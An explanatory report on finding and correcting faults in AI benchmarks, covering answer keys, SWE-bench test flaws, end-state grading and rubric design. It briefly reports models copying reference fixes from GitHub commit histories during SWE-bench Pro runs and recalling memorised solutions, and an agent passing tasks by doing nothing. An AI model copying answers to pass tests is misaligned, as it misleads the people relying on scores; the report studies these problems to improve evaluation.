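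When people reviewed 56 of the major findings, they fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partial matches. If the 73% rate held for all the major findings, about 19% of all the tasks would have a confirmed major fault. But the 56 findings came from only 12 well-known benchmarks, so the rate could be quite different for the other 156 benchmarks.

The agent can also read recordings of earlier attempts at a task, which reveal faults that appear only when the code runs. Using these recordings, it found 14 of the 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had fixed independently. People fully confirmed 23 of 25 sampled findings on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks that OpenAI has stopped using.

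An audit can contain bugs too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) lists repairs to an audit's scoring code. The old code had loaded a version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in which the correct answers always came first. Before trusting an automated audit, a team can plant a few known errors in a copy of the answer key and see whether the audit finds them.

### Why passes need checking too

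If reviewers audit only the items that a system failed, their corrections can raise its score but not lower it. They turn a failure into a pass when they find that the key was wrong and the system right, but they don't look for passes that should have been failures. This approach is tempting because there are fewer items to check, and each comes with a rival answer to consider.

In the earlier example, the system's true accuracy and its score were both 95%. Reviewing the 20 recorded failures would uncover 12 errors in the key, and correcting them would raise the score to 392 out of 400, or 98%. The 12 undeserved passes would remain, so the score would be less accurate than before the audit, even though every correction would be right.

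To correct for this, the team can also review a random sample of the passes. Suppose it checks 100 of the 380 and finds three in which the system and the key share a mistake. That rate suggests about 11 undeserved passes in total, which brings the corrected score back to 95%. Because the sample is small, the corrected score could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 97%. Reporting that range is still better than reporting 98% with no sign of a problem.

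The reviewing lawyer should get the failures and the sampled passes shuffled together, to hide which items are suspect. The lawyer should also work blind, as an adjudicator does.

Published corrections often skip this step. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checking agent on three existing benchmarks, then examined cases where the agent disagreed with the key. It reports revised estimates of the agent's accuracy for two of them, up about 10 points to 94.7% on SciFact and up 11 points to 93% on Factcheck-Bench. Many of the disagreements may well have been errors in the benchmarks, but auditing only disagreements couldn't have lowered either figure, so both are better read as upper estimates.

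After correcting the key, the team may not need to run the system again. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) explains that stored outputs can be scored against the new key if the question and its source material stay the same. If the correction changes what the system reads, such as by supplying a missing amendment, the team needs new outputs because the old ones were based on different input. Either way, the corrected key needs a new version number, and the team should rescore the May outputs along with the July ones.

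### Audit-then-score

Audits usually happen after scores are published, but Huang and colleagues propose building them into the scoring, in a procedure they call audit-then-score. Each item has a reference answer and a written rationale. A system whose answer differs from the reference answer must support its own with evidence. An auditor, who may be a person or another model, compares the two rationales and changes the key only if the new one is stronger. Scoring then uses the updated key.

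The researchers tested this on claims from long AI-written research reports, which PhD-level specialists checked in their own fields. Among these claims they hid 143 with known answers, including 120 in which they had planted an error. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they audited the verdicts of three successively stronger agents. The first, unaided round took about two-thirds of the specialists' total time, and each later round took less as the number of disputes fell.

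The obvious objection is that models are helping to write the key that will be used to grade them. The hidden claims answer part of it. Their correct answers didn't depend on the agents, so the rise in accuracy can't just reflect the experts coming round to the agents' opinions. The results of the first audit round, which can be worked out from the published percentages, show how the experts handled the agents' advice:

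| Expert before the audit | Agent | Claims | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts accepted most of the good corrections and rejected most of the bad ones. But when the agent was wrong and the expert had been right, the expert gave up the correct verdict in 4 of 23 cases. No expert reached the correct verdict on the 16 claims that both had gotten wrong. An error shared by the key and the system causes no dispute, so no one examines it.

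Planted errors may also be easier to argue about than natural ones, since each has a definite flaw for the agent to point to. The study supports using models to raise disputes, but it doesn't show that the resulting key is fair to all models. A system can challenge the key only on answers that were marked wrong, so its challenges can raise its score but never lower it. Systems that had no chance to submit challenges are at a disadvantage. Comparisons are fairer if every system can submit challenges and all systems are scored on the same final key.

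Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could fit the key to the reasoning style of the models that challenge and audit it. They plan to rely mainly on model auditors, which increases that risk, and to bring experts back for another audit once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. For the contract team's 400 contracts, 5% is 20 answers. That set is small enough for a lawyer to decide every dispute. The lawyer should see both answers, each with the clause it relies on, without being told which is the system's and which is the key's. The lawyer should also read a random sample of undisputed contracts in every round, because an amendment that both the system and the key missed will never cause a dispute.

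## Using software tests as the reference for agent tasks

Benchmarks usually grade agent tasks, such as fixing a bug or entering a notice deadline in a database, against software tests or expected end states instead of written answers, but these tests and end states have their own faults.

### How tests and end states produce a grade

The best-known benchmark graded by tests is SWE-bench, from 2023. Each item comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that developers had resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, then edits the code. The harness then runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the developers' fix is in place. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after that fix,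 so they catch damage to other features. The agent's edit, or patch, must pass every test in both groups.

Other benchmarks check the final state of an environment. In τ-bench, simulated customers ask an agent to change flights or return goods, and the agent succeeds only if the database matches the expected outcome, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, gives each conversation its own copy of the database, and every tool call that changes something writes to that copy. At the end, the grader puts the actual and expected databases into a standard format, computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each, and records a pass if they match. A single different character changes the hash, so EVA-Bench separately checks log-in details, which can vary because some callers have more than one valid way to prove their identity.

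*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) grades 507 business tasks by their end state, accepting any sequence of steps that leads to the correct result. For 30 of the tasks, it adds a rubric for the agent's final message, because a database can't show whether the agent gave the customer the right information.

### Why one fix doesn't define a correct one

The developers who wrote SWE-bench's tests already had a fix and wanted to confirm that it worked, so they had no reason to think about other fixes. In a sound benchmark item, every correct solution passes the tests and every wrong one fails. The developers' tests guarantee only that their own fix passes and the unrepaired code fails, so other correct solutions may fail and other wrong ones may pass.

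OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* sorts the resulting faults into four groups.

*Overly strict tests* require details of one implementation that the prompt leaves open. In the item pylint-4551, the agent has to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the issue never mentions. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error before any test of its behaviour runs.

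*Underspecified prompts* omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer. In sympy-18199, the developers' change fixed three issues with a function that finds modular roots, and the tests cover all three. The task description covers only one, a missing root of zero. Models often fix this issue and then fail the tests for the other two.

*Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature. One task asks the agent to let users of NodeBB, a forum program, register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so an agent can pass without doing the main thing requested. This example comes from *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reports an audit of 100 random tasks.

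A *misleading prompt* steers the agent towards behaviour that fails the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

Overly strict tests and underspecified prompts overlap, because in both cases the tests require something the prompt doesn't state. They differ mostly in the fix. A builder could fix the sympy item by adding the two missing issues to its description. The pylint item needs a looser test, because naming the helper function in the description would give away part of the solution.

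Low-coverage tests raise scores, while the other three faults lower them. The errors can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the tests are sound.

### The same faults in end states

Some τ-bench requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, are impossible by design, and the expected end state is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks. It scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o.

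Suppose the agentic version of the invented contract system has to enter each contract's last date for giving notice in a database, and 60 of the 400 contracts give the company no right to leave early. If the expected end state for those 60 is an unchanged database, a system that crashes on every contract will score 15%.

End states can also be too strict or wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed an agent's work on 112 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and disagreed with 11 of the official verdicts. Eight of the 11 were undeserved failures. In one, the customer cancelled two bookings and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered \$708 (\$402 plus \$306), but failed because the grader searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. The undeserved passes included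 an agent that handed a customer to a human colleague without processing the two returns the customer had asked for.

The timing of the check also matters. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose grading function resets the database and replays the reference solution to find the expected state, but never restores the agent's version. A harness that scored the session after this function ran was therefore checking the database left by the reference solution instead of the agent's.

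End-state checks go stale when they depend on something outside the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, had broken because websites changed after its release. They estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. Frozen copies of the websites would have prevented the breakage.

### SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026

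OpenAI knew by 2024 that many SWE-bench items were unfair. One item is a bug report about a scikit-learn function that ignores a setting. To pass, an agent had to add a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

To remove such items, OpenAI recruited 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the description was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A 2 or 3 from any of the three removed the problem. They flagged 61.1% of the problems for unfair tests and 38.3% for underspecified descriptions. Including other faults, the screening removed 68.3%. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators selected 500 of the roughly 540 remaining problems and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on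 the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so an easier mix of problems can't fully explain the increase.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that 59.4% of the 138 problems had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the 138 and covered functionality that the description left out in 18.8%, while 5.1% had other faults.

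These figures set an approximate ceiling on honest scores:

$$0.594 \times 138 \approx 82, \qquad \frac{82}{500} = 16.4\%$$

If no model could pass those 82 problems without having seen the answers, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, or 418 problems. The leading model's score of 80.9% is about 404 problems, which would be only about 14 short of that limit. The limit isn't exact, because a model can sometimes guess an unstated detail.

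A model that has seen the original fix can pass tests that check for details missing from the problem description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its benchmark score. For one Django problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name and the remark that it was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django added it in version 4.1. These signs led OpenAI to run its contamination probes on three models, and all three recalled some fixes or task details. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

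Contamination distorts scores more when the tests are strict, because an agent that remembers the developers' solution passes where one with a correct new solution fails. Any score well above 84% would therefore partly measure memory. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same and use SWE-bench Pro instead.

### The recommendation that lasted five months

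SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. The tasks require longer changes than those in the earlier benchmark, and each description adds a list of requirements to fill gaps in the original issue. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared the day after the recommendation. Its audit found many tests that barely checked the requested feature, as well as requirements lists that revealed implementation details the tests never checked. In one task, the tests required buggy behavior that the project's developers later fixed, so an agent that implemented the feature correctly would fail.

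Models could also look up the answers. In mid-June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied fixes from projects' commit histories, The Decoder reported. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that only 237 of those results held up with GitHub blocked. This differs from contamination in training, and builders can prevent it by cutting off network access and removing the later history from the agent's copy of the code.

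In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit of the 731 tasks, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Ganhotra notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks without listing the faulty tasks. Other teams therefore can't check the verdicts or rescore their own results.

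The July audit began with an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Each flagged task then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents investigated the task several times in a working copy of the project, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed the task, forming a view before they saw the filter's analysis.

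| | Agents, with a researcher's decision | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all 731 with low-coverage tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The "about 30%" figure lies between the two results. The reviews also overlapped on the category of fault in 74% of cases. This percentage measures agreement on the type of fault, not on whether a task was broken. Some disagreement over categories is unsurprising because one missing detail can count as either a strict test or an underspecified prompt, and the engineers more often chose several labels for one task.

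The largest gap was over low-coverage tests. These are harder to spot because they let bad work pass, and people seldom investigate a pass.

### What audits of selected items can establish

Neither of OpenAI's audits used a random sample. The 138 problems were chosen because they were hard for o3, and unfair tests make problems hard, so 59.4% almost certainly overstates the rate of flawed problems in all of SWE-bench Verified. If the engineers' verdicts were right, 16.4% is the minimum rate for the full benchmark, because that audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

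The audit also provides very little evidence about low-coverage tests. If weak tests let o3 consistently pass a problem, the problem never reached the engineers. *SWE-ABS* (2026) looked for this fault by writing stronger tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) reports that these rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. So although OpenAI showed that many failures were undeserved, the true scores weren't necessarily higher than the reported ones.

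SWE-bench Pro's percentages have a similar limitation. They are calculated as if all 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag were sound, but neither review covered those tasks. If one in ten of them were faulty, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to about 40%.

Two later studies covered every task. Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models judged that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. This method flagged 89% of the tasks already known to be overly strict and 4% of those known to be fair. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. A task is flagged even if most developers would choose an approach that passes, so the 23% doesn't cap scores on Verified at 77%. On average, the top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

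To check the flags on SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the suspect tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed them. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches there passed. The difference suggests that the original tests wrongly rejected many patches, but some of the 61% may be wrong in the part that the tests no longer check. If all the patches that newly passed on the flagged tasks were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 solved problems, and 28 of the 30 would change rank.

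Dan and colleagues, some of whom work at Scale AI, reviewed all 731 Pro tasks and repaired or removed 480 (66%). That is over twice OpenAI's estimate, mainly because it includes 247 tasks where the main fault was in the grading software or the computing environment. The main fault was in the instructions or the tests in 212 tasks (29%), which is close to OpenAI's figure even though the two teams defined faults differently. The best system scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks that remain. Unfair grading had caused some of the earlier failures. In one group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, there were 18 that no system had solved in the old version, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those. Some of the success may still come from memorization, since the original fixes were public before the companies trained these models.

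### Checks to run before trusting a test

A passing reference solution shows only that the test accepts the solution the test was written around. To find the faults described here, a benchmark builder needs other submissions whose correct grades are known.

A second correct solution must pass. Its author should work from the prompt alone, without seeing the tests or the reference solution. Dan and colleagues applied this check to repaired instructions, keeping a repair only if a second engineer's blind solution passed the hidden tests. One solution can miss a strict test by happening to make the same choices as the reference. If a test rejects a share $s$ of the correct solutions that people would write, $k$ independent solutions will expose it with probability

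$$1 - (1-s)^k$$

With $s = 0.3$, one solution exposes the fault 30% of the time, and at least one of three does so 66% of the time. Models can supply extra attempts cheaply. Dan and colleagues ran four agent set-ups on every task and flagged 39 tasks that a comparison of the instructions, tests and reference fix had missed. A person still has to check each rejected solution, because it may simply be wrong.

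The tests must reject incomplete solutions. To check this, the builder can remove one requirement at a time from the reference solution and run the tests on each version, which would have exposed the weakness in the NodeBB tests immediately. For the contract system, the builder could submit, for example, the right date in the wrong contract's record, or the right date along with an unwanted change to another contract. Catching the second error requires a check that records that should stay the same have not changed, which Zhu and colleagues recommend for all end-state grading.

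Repairs need both checks, because fixing one fault can create another. One of Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests accepts any absolute file path containing "pylint", including a wrong one such as `/tmp/pylint`. Tightening a test can instead make it reject valid solutions. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, the benchmark that Artificial Analysis adopted in place of SWE-bench Pro. DeepSWE's builders had written the prompts from scratch and reviewed them, but in 29 of the 113 tasks, the reference solution met a requirement that the prompt doesn't state and that most passing solutions skipped. A new test copied from the reference would have failed those solutions, so new tests should be based on the prompt.

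The tests must fail an agent that does nothing. In the repaired SWE-bench Pro, an empty patch fails all 642 tasks and the reference solution passes all of them. When the right action is to change nothing, the builder has to require some other evidence of work. For the 60 contracts that the company has no right to leave early, the contract system could be required to record that fact and cite the clause, so that an untouched database would fail on them too.

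The team should store these submissions with each item and rerun them whenever the test code, the database or the surrounding software changes. If a correct solution from May fails in July, the problem is in the tests or their environment, because the solution hasn't changed and the run doesn't involve a model.

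## Writing and testing a rubric for open-ended answers

Suppose the contract system also writes a one-page memo on the risks of ending each contract early. An answer key or a software test can't grade the whole memo, because two good memos may raise different risks in different words. Scoring the memo by its similarity to a reference answer works badly for the same reason. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal writing, reports that experts' scores for legal summaries correlated at only 0.13 to 0.21 with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a text shares with a reference. An LLM judge that reads one reference answer does better, but it may mark down other sound approaches. On a benchmark of German legal cases, such a judge disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results reached by a different line of reasoning.

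A rubric allows for such differences, though some of its criteria, such as the last date for giving notice, can come from the answer key.

### Deriving the criteria

The team could ask three lawyers to write the memo separately for a handful of contracts. Points that all three make are probably required, while a point that only one makes may be optional. The team could then read the system's memos and add criteria for the mistakes it finds. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of questions about business workbooks, has criteria that each forbid one plausible error, such as counting a contract break whose notice deadline has passed.

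Writing and testing a rubric takes a lot of expert time. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, had three legal experts work on each item in turn, at \$44 to \$74 per expert. At that rate, reference answers and rubrics for 400 contracts would cost about \$53,000 to \$88,000. A shared template is cheaper. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests summaries of clinical evidence, uses one template for every item and fills in the facts of each study. Sharing a template also makes scores comparable across items.

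Models can write the first draft of a rubric, but expert revision matters. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a model drafted criteria from an expert's reference answer, experts rewrote them, and at least one more expert in the field reviewed the result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, reports that replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%. For *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts reviewed 32,274 criteria and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, or about one for every eight criteria.

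### Making each criterion checkable

"Explains the exit terms clearly and completely" is a poor criterion because it combines several requirements and leaves "clearly" to the grader. "States that notice must arrive by 30 September" is much easier to check. The drafting instructions in *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) require each criterion to contain one requirement and the expected fact. They also rule out credit for extra length or a particular method that the task doesn't ask for, so a concise answer can pass every criterion.

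Criteria can overlap even when each is clear. A memo that misses an amendment will give the wrong notice period and therefore the wrong last date, and may lose points for both. According to Nagl, German examination law forbids counting an error twice, so examiners judge the later step against the candidate's own earlier answer. Unlike an exam, which measures skill, this audit measures whether staff can rely on the memo. The team may therefore reasonably deduct points for a wrong date whatever caused it, as long as the rubric makes this explicit.

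Graders can also misapply criteria worded as negatives. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a criterion that a medical answer meets only if it asks no follow-up questions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded an answer made up entirely of follow-up questions, it correctly explained that the answer failed but recorded the criterion as met. Describing the error directly and assigning it negative points is safer.

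### Weights, penalties and disqualifying errors

Here is an invented rubric for the memo, with the result for one output:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct last date for notice | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| States what leaving early would cost | 3 | No | 0 |
| Cites the clause behind each term | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Claims a right to leave that the contract doesn't give | −4 | Yes | −4 |

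The usual score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, with a floor of zero:

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}\right) = \frac{5+2-4}{5+3+2} = \frac{3}{10}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. The penalty doesn't count towards the points available.

If the fourth criterion were a reward instead of a penalty, worth +4 for an answer that "avoids claiming a right that the contract doesn't give", this memo would score 7 out of 14, or 50%. A blank page would score 4 out of 14, or 29%. *GDP.xlsx* marks such criteria with fixed phrases like "should avoid", so the ones an empty response would meet are easy to find.

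The floor also hides information. A memo that contains only the false claim earns −4 and scores zero, the same as a blank page, although it is more dangerous. The average score also depends on when the team applies the floor. If two memos score 80% and −40%, their average is 40% if the team applies the floor to each memo and 20% if it applies the floor only to the average.

Experts usually set the weights by judgement. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a competing benchmark, criticises OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench because its physicians gave no transparent reason for ranking one point above another. The contract team can write a reason beside each weight, then rescore every answer with equal weights. If equal weights reverse a conclusion, the report should say that the conclusion depends on the weights.

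Some criteria won't apply to every contract. For example, a contract that gives no right to leave early may have no exit cost to state. Nagl points out that keeping the points for such a criterion in the maximum score penalises a correct memo, while removing them lets a shorter memo earn full marks. The experts have to decide in advance how to score these cases, and graders should record "not applicable" separately from "not met".

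Finally, some errors should fail an output whatever else it gets right. A memo that meets all four criteria in the table scores 6 out of 10, so it would pass at a 60% pass mark even though staff who relied on it might break the contract. Nagl describes a severe case from a Polish study of an exam for the public-procurement appeals board. A judge given the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis awarded three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nobody tested whether a list of disqualifying errors would have fixed this, but without one the judge had no instruction to treat those errors as decisive.

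### HealthBench, a rubric benchmark written by physicians

HealthBench, released in May 2025, applies the same kind of scoring on a large scale. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build it. It contains 5,000 conversations, and the model under test answers the last message in each. Some conversations are synthetic and others come from people trying to make models fail. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 unique criteria. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 marks which ones an answer meets.

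OpenAI checked a small part of HealthBench by collecting further physicians' judgements on 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations and had been validated by several physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed the resulting 60,896 judgements of 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so kappa would be about 0.36 if every case had exactly two graders. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another.

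Rewording the criteria might not reduce disagreement much, because which criterion the physicians were applying explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Adding a missing fact to the item may therefore help more than rewording the criterion, although Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing context and ambiguous phrasing explain only about 3% of the variation.

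The check also leaves out the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations, so how consistently people would apply those is unknown.

Since releasing HealthBench, OpenAI has begun adjusting its scores for length because longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains. An answer loses 2.99 points on a 100-point scale for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and a shorter one gains points at the same rate. This adjustment can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 50.7 before adjustment and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 50.9, but Luna's answers were about 350 characters shorter on average, so it leads 53.3 to 51.4 after adjustment. Adjusted and unadjusted scores are both reported as HealthBench scores, but they aren't comparable.

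### Three tests of a rubric

To check whether people who apply the rubric agree, the team can have two lawyers grade the same memos separately and calculate kappa for each criterion. Graders usually agree more on yes-or-no criteria than on finer scales, but Nagl warns that this is partly because yes-or-no criteria discard information. Graders also agree easily on trivial criteria, such as whether the memo mentions termination.

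To check that a rubric separates known good outputs from known bad ones, Nagl recommends starting with extreme cases. A blank answer, an off-topic answer and a copy of the question should score near zero, and the reference answer should score high. The next step is to score altered copies of a real answer. Padding the answer must not raise its score, and removing a decisive reason must lower it. *FinProBench* (2026), a finance benchmark, similarly tests each rubric on an expert's work and on model-written alternatives.

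Rubrics written by experts can still fail this test. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to complete 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and 51 lawyers assessed the outputs. Legal experts had written the rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it. Lawyers who compared two outputs directly chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When lawyers scored outputs with the rubric, the higher-level output came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, barely better than chance. On any single criterion, the two outputs earned the same points in about three-quarters of comparisons.

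A rubric's total score should match experts' overall judgement. To test this, a lawyer can decide whether each memo is fit to send before seeing the rubric, and the team then checks whether the same memos pass under the rubric. Correlation isn't enough, because a rubric that scores every memo 20 points too high could correlate perfectly with the lawyer's scores and still pass memos that the lawyer would reject.

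### Clarifying a rubric without human labels

A rubric can improve on the first test without improving on the third. Han and Kim studied the shortcut of having a model rewrite the clauses that judges interpret differently. They used five judges from three providers and three datasets with human ratings: SummEval (news summaries), HealthBench and USR (chatbot conversations). They split each rubric into smaller criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote those with the most disagreement. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way. No human ratings influenced the edits. The evaluation took 129,770 requests to the judges and cost \$237.

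On SummEval, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha. Rewriting the control criteria had almost no effect, so choosing the disputed ones mattered. But agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. The estimated change was −0.007 on Kendall's tau, which compares rankings, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards Han and Kim set in advance.

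The likely explanation is that a model without human labels has no information about which reading of an ambiguous clause the experts intended. The judges then agree on a reading that may be wrong. The HealthBench result is weak evidence either way, because the edits affected only 15% of the cases tested. Han and Kim suggest using judges' disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a few human labels to decide what those clauses should mean.

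### Letting a model revise the rubric

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* that unsupervised revision can do much more damage. Their main test used security reports on 12 invented cloud systems with planted weaknesses, so they knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if the judge answered yes to every check in the rubric. Under this rule, if ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, independently of one another, only $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of correct reports pass.

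The researchers started with a hand-written rubric that passed 97% of correct reports. For four rounds, they asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review it for gaps and ambiguity. The final rubric passed 6% of correct reports, and 11% in a second run. Opus had added requirements that were not in the task, especially advice on how to fix each weakness. Swapping the judge model changed the results by only a few points.

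A rubric that rejects most correct reports could easily still score well on a standard validation set. One model-written rubric passed only 5.6% of correct reports but rejected 98.6% of flawed ones, so it would be 89% accurate on a set where 90% of the reports are flawed. The team should therefore report the two rates separately.

Revision could also make a rubric too lenient. Asgari and colleagues had Opus revise the model-written rubric once, using 36 reports labelled pass or fail. The revision raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to over 80%, and added a check for any other real weakness the report had left out. Opus later deleted this check as vague from nearly every system's rubric. The share of unexpected omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another.

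To limit the damage, the researchers tried four acceptance checks on proposed changes. One measures what each rubric item contributes. If $k$ items fail the same report, each gets $1/k$ of the credit when the report is flawed, or $1/k$ of the blame when it is correct. If only one item fails a flawed report, that item has a unique catch, and deleting it would let the report through.

| Acceptance check | Rule | Damage that got through |
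|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Reject a revision that worsens results on labelled reports | One revision cut correct reports passed from 96% to 71% on other systems |
| Freeze | Protect items that came from people or labels; block new ones that fail over half of all reports | New items that failed a minority of correct reports |
| Credit and blame | Keep items with a unique catch; block new ones that fail a correct labelled report | Deletion of the omissions item, because too few labelled reports showed its value |
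| Freeze plus credit and blame | Apply both sets of rules | A rewritten item that the software mistook for a new one |

The combined check kept nine of ten revised rubrics within five points of their starting quality. But it needs labelled outputs, and Asgari and colleagues recommend at least two examples of each rare flaw. It can also preserve a rubric's failure to detect certain flaws. The original hand-written rubric detected none of the unexpected omissions, and in the runs reported in detail, revising it under the combined check did not change that. On SummEdits, a set of summaries with human labels, the combined check recovered only about half of what revision had lost.

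All the judges and revisers were Claude models, and each comparison used only 24 to 36 correct security reports. A drop from 97% to 6% is too large to be chance, but differences of a few points could be. One bad criterion would probably affect the contract team's points system less than a rule that requires reports to pass every criterion. Allowing a single "no" raised the model-written rubric's pass rate for correct reports from 6% to 69%.

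When revision ends, the team freezes the rubric under a version number. The plan for *EvidenceAgentBench* is to settle reviewers' differences in writing, then freeze the result as version 1.0. As with the answer key, if the team corrects the rubric later, it must assign a new version number and regrade the earlier answers.

### Do checklists reward mentioning things?

Critics argue that checklists count the points an answer covers and miss its overall quality, so a memo that lists every risk can score well even if it buries the most important one. Medical educators have debated this for decades. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites a 1998 study of clinical exams in which experts' overall ratings were more reliable and more valid than checklists. HealthBench may be open to the same criticism, since completeness accounts for nearly 40% of its criteria and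 tracks the overall score most closely, according to BiopharmaTrend's *OpenAI introduces open benchmark to assess AI performance in realistic healthcare scenarios*.

The medical evidence is mixed, however. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* assessed 45 physicians performing heart scans. Both methods distinguished levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. The checklist used a five-point scale for each item instead of yes or no, which may have helped.

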